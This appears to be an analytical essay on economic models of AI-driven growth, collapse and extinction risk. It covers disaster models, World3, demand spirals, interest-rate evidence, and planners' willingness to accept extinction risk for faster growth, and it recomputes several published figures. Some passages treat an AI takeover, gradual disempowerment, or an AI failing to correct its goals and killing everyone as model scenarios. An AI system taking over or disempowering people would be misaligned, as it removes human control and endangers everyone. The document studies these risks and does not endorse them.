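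Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, ask instead why interest rates have risen since 2020. They study the natural rate, the real rate investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point. In three-day windows around 26 AI releases, their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of the rise and monetary policy for none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle. They took most of their release dates from Andrews and Farboodi, so this is a useful check with different measures but not independent evidence.

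At the end of March 2026, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin gives this figure in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He considers it well within historical norms and far below where it would be if investors expected transformative AI soon. He also notes that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably raises rates by itself. Even if a hazard of 2.75% explained the entire rate, the calculation above would put the long-run fall in output at about 14%.

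Investors could be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, they left open whether low rates meant that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. This matters less for output before a catastrophe, because people who don't expect one won't save less in anticipation of it, even if they are mistaken.

### Safety spending, disruption and reorganisation

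A frightened society might also move resources into safety or defence. Growiec and Prettner call for a large and immediate increase in AI safety research, and Jones describes his earlier work, in which a society that grows richer may do best to redirect innovation towards saving lives. Work on safety or defence still counts as output, and only a ban on dangerous production reduces output directly.

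The effect of safety spending on output depends on what people give up to pay for it. If they spend 5% of output on safety and cut consumption by the same amount, total output stays the same, though living standards fall. If they cut investment instead, it drops from 21% to 16% of output, and output ends up about 13% lower. The first half of that fall takes about 20 years.

Disruption can reduce output much faster. A cyberattack that idled a tenth of all workers and machines would reduce output by a tenth the same day. A war that destroyed a fifth of the capital but left the workforce and supply chains intact would lower output by only about 7% in today's economy, but by 20% in a fully automated economy, where output is proportional to capital. The 7% figure is probably too low for any serious war, because wars also break supply chains.

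A more popular story about disruption is less convincing. A February 2026 essay by Citrini, written as if in June 2028, describes companies replacing office workers with AI, the workers spending less, and companies responding with more automation. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin objects that the income from production has to go to someone, and someone has to buy what the economy produces. Total spending could still fall if the new owners of that income hoarded it and policymakers did nothing. But output keeps rising even in the essay, so it describes workers losing their incomes more than a fall in GDP.

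Output can also grow slowly at first for a reason unrelated to catastrophe. When companies adopt a major technology, they spend time retraining staff, redesigning work and writing new software. Statistics leave out much of this investment, so measured productivity dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If 2% of all working time went into uncounted reorganisation, measured output would be about 1.3% lower. Spread over four years, that would reduce annual growth by about a third of a percentage point.

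In a talk published by the San Francisco Fed as *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones says that technologies such as electricity and information technology take decades to raise GDP because factories and organisations have to change as well. He cites research in which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expect AI to slow growth at first for this reason, as those technologies did. This delay applies to benign scenarios as much as to catastrophic ones, so it would not explain an early dip that appeared only on a chart's extinction line.

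### Why output may rise first

The strongest force at present is investment in AI, which raises output. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 figure at roughly double. The increase alone equals about 1.2% of US GDP. It adds less than that to GDP, because imported equipment doesn't count and some of the workers and materials would otherwise have produced something else. Still, these companies are plainly investing as if they expect a future. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, so the boom could also end in a slump without any catastrophe.

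Households might also save more. In *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca models households that expect their wealth to determine their share of the gains from AI, so they race to save before the technology arrives. Consumption falls at first, but the extra capital eventually raises it above its original level, even if transformative AI never arrives. This motive would counter the fear of extinction, which discourages saving, and could outweigh it if people thought survival was likely and being poor in an automated economy would be terrible.

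If AI speeds up growth, the effect of lower saving is hard to see. A 2% hazard lowers growth by about one percentage point in the first year, so output still accelerates if AI adds three points. Total output would also keep growing under gradual disempowerment, even as people received less and less of it.

### How large and how early each fall could be

The table ranks the explanations by the size and speed of the fall each could cause. The figures for investment, work and safety spending are for the economy without trend growth.

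| Explanation | Size of the fall | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| War or failure of essential systems | No clear limit, 10% or more is plausible | Within days or months of the shock |
| People stop working | 24% if a third of workers quit | Immediate, but probably only near the end |
| Less investment before a known date | 26% with decades of notice, 15% with ten years | Builds up until the final day |
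| Less investment under a constant hazard | 11% at a hazard of 2%, 33% at 10% | Half of it takes 7 to 11 years |
| Safety spending that replaces investment | 13% if it takes 5% of output | Half of it takes about 20 years |
| Productivity J-curve | 1 to 2% of measured output | First years of adoption, then reverses |

Only disruption and mass quitting could make output drop steeply within a year or two. Lower investment could eventually reduce output as much, but investment would fall early only if people were convinced of the danger years in advance, and there is little sign of that in 2026 interest rates. With normal technological progress, the result would also look more like stagnation than decline. So if a chart shows output falling steeply for several years before extinction, the most plausible cause within a single history is a series of wars or breakdowns, and the chart's author should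 say which.

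## Collapses that leave survivors

Wars and breakdowns have cut output steeply many times, and most of the affected countries recovered at least partly. Economists can therefore measure both the fall in output and the recovery, which would be impossible after an extinction. The path after the drop matters as much as the drop itself, because a 30% loss of output does far less harm if the economy regains it within ten years than if the loss is permanent and leaves every later generation poorer.

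### A sudden and permanent loss

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted the falls of 15% or more in GDP per person in 35 countries over a hundred years. He excluded five postwar slumps, in which governments demobilised but consumer spending mostly didn't fall. That left 60 falls, so each country's risk of entering one was about 1.7% a year. The average loss was 29%. Ten countries lost 45% or more, and Germany and Greece lost 64% around the Second World War. In the United States, output per person fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933.

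In Barro's model, output per person normally grows at a steady rate with small random variations. Each year there is also a probability p of a disaster that instantly removes a fraction b of output:

output after the disaster = (1 − b) · output before it

Growth then resumes at its old rate from the lower level. At 1.9% growth, an economy that loses 29% takes 18 years to regain its old level and stays below its old trend permanently.

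An extinction hazard m reduces the growth of the expected path from g to g − m, as shown earlier. Permanent partial losses reduce it to g − p·b, and extinction is the case in which b equals 1. With Barro's figures, p·b is 1.7% times 29%, or about 0.5 percentage points. The expected path therefore looks the same for a 1.7% yearly risk of losing 29% of output as for a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction.

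People prepare for these two dangers in opposite ways. Savings are useless to the dead but extremely valuable to impoverished survivors. If safe bonds always pay out and every disaster is the same size, Barro's interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + θ·g − p · [(1 − b)^(−θ) − 1]

With θ at 4, a 1.7% yearly risk of losing 30% lowers the real interest rate by 5.4 percentage points, whereas an equal risk of extinction would raise it by 1.7. The fall is smaller if governments default or let inflation erode their debts, as many did during the world wars. Barro finds that US real interest rates were low during most major wars, which fits the theory.

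This complicates the bond-market evidence in the previous section. Yields fell around the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, and a growing fear of a survivable collapse would lower them. This is only one of several explanations, but it means low interest rates don't rule out widespread worry about AI. Investment also wouldn't necessarily weaken before a collapse that people expected. In a version of Barro's model with capital, a higher risk of disaster makes people save more whenever θ is above 1.

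### Declines that take years and partly reverse

Barro treated each fall as a single jump to keep the mathematics simple, although most of the falls in his data took several years. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2010), by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues including Barro, drops this simplification. It uses 2,685 yearly observations of consumer spending per person from 24 countries, with each country's data starting between 1890 and 1914, to estimate how long disasters last and how much of the loss is permanent.

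They identified 53 disasters. The average one lasts about six years and lowers consumption by about 30% compared with normal growth, and roughly half of that loss later disappears. In their model, an average year of disaster reduces consumption by about 11%, of which 2.5 points are permanent and the rest fades. Six such years therefore reduce consumption by only 27% at the lowest point, because much of the early loss has faded before the later losses occur.

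The table compares this typical disaster with an instant, permanent loss of the same depth. It assumes that half of the temporary loss fades each year, a rate that reproduces the 27% low point.

| Years after the start | Sudden, permanent loss (no disaster = 100) | Slide with partial recovery (no disaster = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 89 |
| 2 | 73 | 84 |
| 4 | 73 | 77 |
| 6 | 73 | 73 |
| 8 | 73 | 83 |
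| 10 | 73 | 85 |
| 20 | 73 | 86 |

Over 20 years, people lose about 5.5 years' worth of normal consumption in the sudden collapse and about 3.3 in the gradual decline, although both reach the same low point.

The shape of a disaster matters to investors too. Shares lose value in disasters, just when people most need money, so investors hold them only if they earn more than safe assets in normal times. This extra return is called the equity premium. At the same level of risk aversion, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a premium of 47% a year if disasters are instant and permanent, 10% if they are permanent but take several years, and 4.8% with the partial recoveries in the data. The last figure matches what investors have earned, after an adjustment for companies' debts. Barro concluded in his 2006 paper that longer disasters hardly changed his results, but in his test each loss was still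 permanent and arrived all at once within a longer period. The later estimate is more convincing because it follows consumption through each disaster.

The disasters differed more than the averages show. The permanent loss after the Second World War was about 7% in France but 48% in South Korea, where the model treats 1940 to 1960 as one long disaster. Averaging also understates the low point when countries reach it at different times. If one country is down 30% in year 2 and still down 10% in year 8, while another is down 5% in year 2 and 30% in year 8, the average loss is 17.5% in year 2 and 20% in year 8, although each country's loss reached 30%.

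Recovery may also depend on the cause. Nakamura and colleagues cite Cerra and Saxena's study of 190 countries from 1960 to 2001, which found that output partly recovered after civil wars but not after financial crises. The one-half figure comes mostly from the two world wars and the Great Depression, so it may be too hopeful for a collapse that starts in the banking system.

### Growth that overshoots a limit

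In both of these models, disasters are external shocks. In World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, growth itself causes a collapse. The Donella Meadows Project classifies World3 as a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities such as capital, population and pollution affect one another through feedback and delays.

The main loop starts as in the growth models described earlier, with output paying for more factories. But growth uses up resources that can't be renewed, and as the best deposits run out, a rising share of capital has to go into extracting the rest. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy growing at 10% a year, growth would fall to 5% if extraction tied up a third of the capital, and would stop at two thirds. The economy can't stay at this peak, because even constant output keeps depleting the deposits. The share needed for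 extraction rises further, investment no longer covers wear, and the capital stock shrinks. (These numbers only illustrate the loop and don't come from World3.)

The curves rise for decades, level off and then fall. *Update to limits to growth* lists food production as the first to fall, followed by industrial output and then population. In the "standard run", according to an article on the website Resilience, industrial output starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population about ten years later. Between those dates, population grows while industrial output shrinks, so output per person falls faster than total output. In the Black Death, by contrast, deaths came first and survivors gained.

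Economists mainly object that scarcity raises prices, which gives people reasons to use less, find new deposits and invent substitutes. A model that leaves too little room for these responses will produce a collapse whatever the data. The model's creators reply that markets and technology respond late and imperfectly, and that every response takes time, capital, energy and materials. They add that simulations with very effective technology still tend to end in collapse if nothing else changes. The first part of this reply is good, but the simulations are weak evidence to anyone who doubts the model that produced them.

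Comparisons with real data don't settle the dispute. Earlier tests by Graham Turner found that the data most closely matched a scenario that ends in collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the model's inputs to fit the record better in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, and still obtained a collapse in the coming decade, though most peaks were higher and came a few years later than before the adjustment. But an economy heading for collapse and one that will level off safely can look alike while both are growing. Data from before the peak therefore show that World3 describes growth fairly well, but are weak evidence about whether its limits are real.

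Delays in reacting to shortages matter more if AI makes the economy grow much faster. If people take ten years to react, resource use rises by 22% in that time at 2% annual growth, but ninefold at 25%. AI might also shorten the delay by finding substitutes sooner, so the outcome depends on whether it speeds up growth or the reaction more.

### Damage that grows with the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. If it is, a disaster comes at an unpredictable date and does damage proportional to the technology's productivity. Some industries may then be unable to return to the old technology.

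A formula in their *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the largest damage at which an industry should still adopt the technology. After some rearranging, the rule is to adopt it if

1 − o ≥ h · [o/(ρ − g_old) − (1 − d)/(ρ − g_new)]

All amounts are fractions of what the new technology produces today. The old technology produces o, and d is the yearly damage after a disaster. The old and new technologies improve at rates g_old and g_new, and h is the yearly chance of a disaster that the industry can't reverse. The left side is the gain from using the new technology now. The right side is the yearly chance of disaster multiplied by the industry's loss, which is the value of a future with the old technology minus the value of a future stuck with the new one.

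Suppose the old technology produces 80% as much as the new one and improves by 2% a year. The discount rate is 5%, the chance of an irreversible disaster is 0.25% a year, and the damage would be twice the new technology's output. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the expected loss is 19% of its output, just below the gain of 20%, so the industry should adopt it. If it improves by 4%, the expected loss rises to 32%, and the industry should wait. Faster progress is a reason for caution because the damage grows with the technology, but only if the damage is greater than the technology's output (d above 1). If the damage is smaller, faster progress favours adoption.

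Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and usually faster later. Unregulated companies adopt too fast if others bear part of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries.

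After a disaster in this model, the economy drops suddenly, as in Barro's, but the loss can keep growing. Suppose industries that make up 10% of an economy start causing damage worth twice their output and can't stop. Output minus damage falls at once from 100 to 80, and the gap widens every year if those industries' technology improves faster than the rest. GDP might show none of this, since it counts what the industries sell and usually leaves out the harm they do. The model also can't be used for the 20–30% growth rates that Growiec and Prettner consider, because its formula works only if growth is slower than the discount rate.

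### Lost wages and falling demand

Displaced workers could also set off a collapse by spending less, as in the Citrini essay described earlier. Chen (2026) models this process in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* and presents the result as a stress test, not a forecast. In Chen's model, weaker sales reduce profits, which pushes companies to replace more workers, and spending falls further.

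The link to spending depends on who receives the income. Chen assumes that 85% of income from work goes into consumption, but only 15% of income from capital. If s is labour's share of output, consumption as a share of output is

C/Y = 0.85·s + 0.15·(1 − s)

At today's labour share of 56%, consumption is 54% of output. If labour's share dropped to 36% and output stayed the same, consumption would fall by about 26%, to 40% of output. Chen acknowledges that owners of capital actually spend 30 to 40% of their capital income. If they spent 35%, consumption would fall by only 16%.

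The spiral has three possible outcomes. If new kinds of work appear as fast as AI replaces the old ones, labour's share doesn't fall. If replacement is somewhat faster, labour's share declines and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, each round of job losses causes a larger one, and labour's share falls toward zero unless the government intervenes. Creating new tasks raises the threshold, and large, early transfers to households can stop the fall. In one simulation, transfers worth 10% of output after half a year keep labour's share above 40%. Falling prices can also protect workers by increasing what their wages can buy.

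Chen's numbers don't support the claim that the spiral explodes in the most extreme scenario. Without new tasks, the formula for the threshold is

g* = f · (1 − βc)/(βc)

where β is the strength of the feedback from weak demand (0.30), c is the share of wages that workers spend (0.85), and f is how strongly replacement responds to better AI (0.15). The result is about 0.44, and new tasks raise it slightly. AI would therefore have to improve by at least 44% a year, but Chen's three scenarios assume 5%, 20% and 40%. The printed proof has a more basic problem. Its stability condition becomes easier to meet as AI replaces workers faster, which is the opposite of what the text claims. It is also hard to see why labour's share would reach zero when Chen assumes that AI can take over only about half of all tasks.

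The simulations are still useful illustrations of a slump without an explosion. Over ten years, consumption falls by 5 to 12% in the 20% scenario and by 15 to 30% in the 40% scenario, compared with a 5% fall in American consumption in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Output could fall, but it could also rise because AI keeps producing. Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions. In the median one, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of them, demand ended more than 30% too low. That 14% is a share of the assumptions tried, and it would be the probability of such a shortfall only if those assumptions were as likely in reality as they were in Chen's sampling.

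Chen's model includes little detail on what happens to the income that capital owners don't spend. If they lend it to companies that build data centres or houses, total demand needn't fall. Halperin makes a similar objection to the Citrini essay. A deep slump requires this lending to break down, and Chen describes one way this could happen, through mortgages. For a typical reliable borrower, a permanent 20% loss of income raises the yearly risk of default from about 2% to 18%. This would threaten the whole banking system only if many borrowers lost income at the same time and couldn't renegotiate their loans.

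The evidence from wages is weak. Between 2019 and 2023, pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but this was already happening between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. The additional slowdown is not statistically significant in Chen's 22 occupation groups.

### Four curves and the evidence behind them

In Barro's disaster, output drops suddenly, then runs parallel to its old path at a lower level. His record of past disasters supports the size of the drop but not its suddenness. In the slide with partial recovery, output falls gradually and then regains about half of the loss. This path has the best evidence, because Nakamura and colleagues estimated the decline and the recovery from the same yearly data.

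The overshoot path rises for a long time, rounds off at a peak and then falls, with nothing in the model to stop the decline. So far the data have tested only the rise. The demand spiral has to be plotted as two lines, because consumption falls while output may stay level or keep rising. In the nearest precedent, the Great Depression, the two fell together, and American consumption eventually regained about half of its 26% loss. The Depression shows that weak demand can do enormous damage, but automation didn't cause it.

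Historical data are even less useful for estimating how often an AI collapse might happen. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of Barro's 60 disasters, so the evidence on worldwide disasters consists of three events, none caused by a new technology that replaced people. The record probably leaves out some of the worst cases, since both studies rely on long and nearly unbroken statistics. Iraq, for example, lost 75% of its output per person between 1987 and 1991 but isn't among Barro's 35 countries.

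The historical record is a better guide to recovery, though it is probably too optimistic. After past disasters, survivors still knew how to run farms, factories and governments, and undamaged countries could supply food, machines and loans. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that even when a worldwide disaster began, about 38% of countries escaped it. An AI-driven financial slump might leave all these advantages intact, and if so, it is reasonable to expect a partial recovery within about ten years. If AI stopped working everywhere after people had forgotten how to manage without it, survivors would lack the skills and outside help that past recoveries relied on.

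## How the models weigh faster growth against extinction

The growth rate g and the hazard rate m shape the output path. Whether that path is worth the risk of extinction depends on other assumptions: risk aversion θ, the discount rate ρ, and how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Two economists who differ on these assumptions can agree on a path with 10% yearly output growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, yet disagree about whether to take it.

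In some of the models above, people choose how much to save or to spend on safety, so the preference parameters θ and ρ also affect the path. In most of the calculations below, growth and risk are fixed in advance, and preferences affect only whether faster growth is judged to be worth the risk of extinction.

### Utility with and without a ceiling

Utility is a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and θ measures how quickly the extra benefit shrinks. Jones uses the formula

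u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or u(c) = ū + log c when θ = 1

Here c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's American average. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Without ū, utility would be negative at every level of consumption whenever θ is above 1.

If θ is above 1, the exponent 1−θ is negative, so the second term shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. If θ is exactly 1, utility rises slowly but without limit.

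Setting ū requires evidence on how people trade money against survival. US policymakers value an average life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for yearly consumption per person. In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption. Today's value of 6 makes ū equal to 6 if θ is 1, and 7 if θ is 2.

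| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility if θ = 1 | Utility if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

With θ at 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. Someone who expected to stay at today's consumption level would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven risk of immediate death in return for infinite consumption. With θ at 1, a large enough gain in consumption justifies any risk short of certain death.

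### Forty years of AI, or none

Jones first applies these formulas to a simple choice, in the paper later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption by g, here 10%, and carries a probability m of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

m · v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the chance of extinction, m, multiplied by the value of what people would lose, v, and the right side is the gain in consumption, g. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale both sides equally. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop accepting the risk when it reaches g/m.

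With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, g/m is 10, and people should stop when v reaches that level. With log utility (θ = 1), v is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. With θ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% risk. With θ at 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

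At a hazard of 2%, g/m is 5, which is below the starting value of life of 6, so the best choice is never to use the AI. Using it is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. This threshold is the same for every θ in these examples because they all begin with the same value of life. Risk aversion affects only how long people should keep using the AI once they start.

The sharp switch from 40 years to none depends on the value of life, v, which is uncertain. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones puts yearly consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower v from 6 to about 4.5. At a 2% hazard, someone with log utility would then use the AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk, instead of not using it at all.

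All the growth and risk in this static model arrive at once, so it has no output path before the loss. The 33% and 4% are useful for judging a gamble, but they can't be used to explain why output would rise, flatten or decline before reaching zero.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

The second model in the same paper has a one-off risk at the start, followed by steady growth for the survivors. A planner compares the total value of the future with and without AI. If θ is 2, this value per person is

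7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the rate at which the value of later years shrinks. Jones sets r at 2%, made up of 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for the yearly chance that any individual dies. The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from the start, and the second is what people lose by taking time to get there.

The future is worth 325 with ordinary growth of 2%, 342 with growth of 10%, and 350 with infinite consumption from the first day. The planner should accept the AI as long as the chance of survival multiplied by the new value exceeds 325. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption. The 7.1% figure is half the one-in-seven risk calculated above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. Jones says in an article by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2024)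 that growth of 10% "would be just as good as a singularity".

The acceptable risk rises if AI also cures diseases. Suppose it halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Then r falls to 1.5%, the future with 10% growth is worth 458, and the acceptable risk is 29%. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, and these years are directly comparable with those that extinction would take away.

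| Risk aversion θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns are the best argument in the paper for taking a large risk, because their results don't depend on log utility. But they assume that the choice is between risky AI now and no comparable medical progress ever. If a slower programme or specialised medical AI could produce most of the same cures, taking the risk would only bring them sooner, and the acceptable risk would be much lower.

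Jones notes that delaying may be best while safety research can still reduce the danger. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that builds on his model, calculates how long the delay should be. According to a correction added in August 2025, the original code could return a local optimum instead of the best answer overall, and with the corrected code a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

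### What spending on safety could buy

If someone is going to develop AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to respond to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones treats the comparison cautiously because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, avoiding the pandemic was worth 28% of a year's GDP.

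The value of life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6% of GDP a year. This figure assumes that the spending removes the whole risk, but it may remove only part of it.

In the full model, society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years and then faces a one-off risk of extinction. Rearranged into yearly shares, the formula for the remaining risk is

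p₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^(s·T)]

p₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. ξ is the part of this removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case p₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. A year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts as many future people as are alive today. He then runs 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2%, and the average share is 8.1%. In 65% of the simulations society should spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it should spend nothing, because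 the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. For the US, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

These shares look far too high for a life worth $10 million. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in units of ten years' GDP when it calculates the effect of spending, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so benefits count for about ten times too much relative to costs.

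With matching units, the best amount to spend is zero in the main case, and probably in most of the simulations too. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the 8.3% share applies to an initial risk of 5% instead of 0.5%. A 5% risk is within the range of expert opinion, since the survey of AI researchers cited in the paper has median answers of 5% or 10%, though not specifically for the next ten years. The case for very large budgets therefore needs a risk of several per cent, or safety work much more effective than the main case assumes.

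The case for smaller budgets is stronger. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that would cost each American around $2,800, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Someone who puts the initial risk at 1% would only have to believe that $1 trillion could cut that risk by a thirtieth.

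Nobody has measured whether safety spending could reduce the risk. The slides describe the calculation as incomplete until someone can say how effective such spending is, and the value of one half for ξ is an assumption with no supporting data. The formula also assumes that spending can't increase the risk, although a badly directed safety budget could fund more powerful AI.

### Why Growiec and Prettner tolerate so little risk

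Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the growth that follows an AI takeover. In their preferred case, θ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28%. In one passage they write this as 0.0028%, which is a hundred times too low, but they use the correct figure in their later discussion.

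The extinction risk the planner accepts depends heavily on θ. When θ is 2, the planner accepts a risk of only about one in 87,000. When θ is 1, the planner accepts a 45% risk. When θ is 0.7, the benefits of growth are infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones's second model, with a higher θ and slower growth, allows a risk of 4.9%. Most of the gap comes from how much each model values a year of life. Growiec and Prettner use the formula

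u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Utility is zero at the minimum, so the model has no separate ū. The value of a year of life instead depends on how far today's consumption is above subsistence:

v(C) = (C^(θ−1) − 1)/(θ−1)

They start from today's consumption but don't report the value they use for it. It is almost certainly about 47,000, because that reproduces their results for θ at 1, 1.5 and 2. This implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

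The number looks like yearly consumption per American in dollars. If so, consumption of $47,000 a year would make a year of life worth about $20 million, and the survival minimum would be one dollar a year. The dollar amount probably went into the formula without being divided by a realistic cost of subsistence.

A starting value of 16 makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption when θ is 1.5, because 2 · (√16 − 1) is 6. If average consumption is $47,000, the survival minimum is then about $2,900 a year, or $8 a day, which is much more believable. For this θ, the equations for total welfare simplify to

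W = 2 · [1/ρ − 1/(√C₀ · (ρ + g/2))]

With C₀ at 16 and ρ at 3%, welfare is 53.8 at 1.75% growth and 63.9 at 30% growth. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 53.8/63.9, or about 16%. Growiec and Prettner don't make this calculation. The last column below uses their equations with lower starting values, chosen so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in every row.

| Risk aversion θ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth, starting from 47,000 | Acceptable risk in their table | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
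|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The correction matters little with log utility but a great deal at higher values of θ. At θ = 2 the two sets of economists now roughly agree, since 8% is close to the 7.1% Jones finds for a singularity. Even a subsistence cost of only $1,000 a year would raise the acceptable risk in the preferred case to about 9%.

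The planner's other tolerances also change when the starting value is lowered to 16. In the preferred case, the planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The lower starting value reduces this to 63 years. They also consider an AI that starts with good goals but may fail to correct them, killing everyone after 50 years. If there is also an immediate risk of 0.003%, the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this failure in their table, but 68% with the lower starting value. For a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, they conclude that the planner should never choose AI. With the lower starting value, the planner would choose AI if each doubling of consumption added no more than about 0.035 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

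The near-zero tolerance for extinction risk therefore comes from an extreme value of life, which the paper neither states nor defends. This does not make a 16% risk of extinction reasonable. A planner could have good reasons to value human survival far above what individuals pay for their own safety, but those reasons should be explicit in the model.

The other main conclusion, that society should give up a great deal to avoid the danger, depends less on this choice, because Growiec and Prettner calculate it with log utility. Their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the figure is still 80%. Even after so large a cut, 30% growth would return people to their old level of consumption within about seven years. Like the first estimate from the value of life, these figures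 are the most the planner would give up for complete safety, and the paper gives no evidence that any amount of spending could achieve it.

### Whose risk aversion, and whose future

All these results assume a single planner with one set of preferences, but real people differ in income as well as temperament. With θ at 2 in Jones's simple model, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. At a hazard of 2%, the poorer person would want to use the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction, while the richer person would refuse even at 1%. The model has no rule for settling their disagreement, although extinction would affect them both.

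The decision may also rest with a few political leaders or heads of AI companies. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks, and they include low values of θ partly to represent this. In the slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than most people. Even cautious leaders may feel they have to continue. In Gilson's article, Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory expects the others to go ahead anyway and concludes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. A company also bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies. The planner's tolerance for risk can therefore be used to criticise decisions about AI, but it is a poor prediction of what decision-makers will do.

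Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that if the vast number of people who might one day live count fully, governments should cut existential risk even if doing so demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Democratic governments can't base their catastrophe policy on that reasoning. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, already justifies spending much more on prevention. The unit problem described above weakens one numerical example of this argument, but the principle still holds wherever spending lowers the risk cheaply enough.

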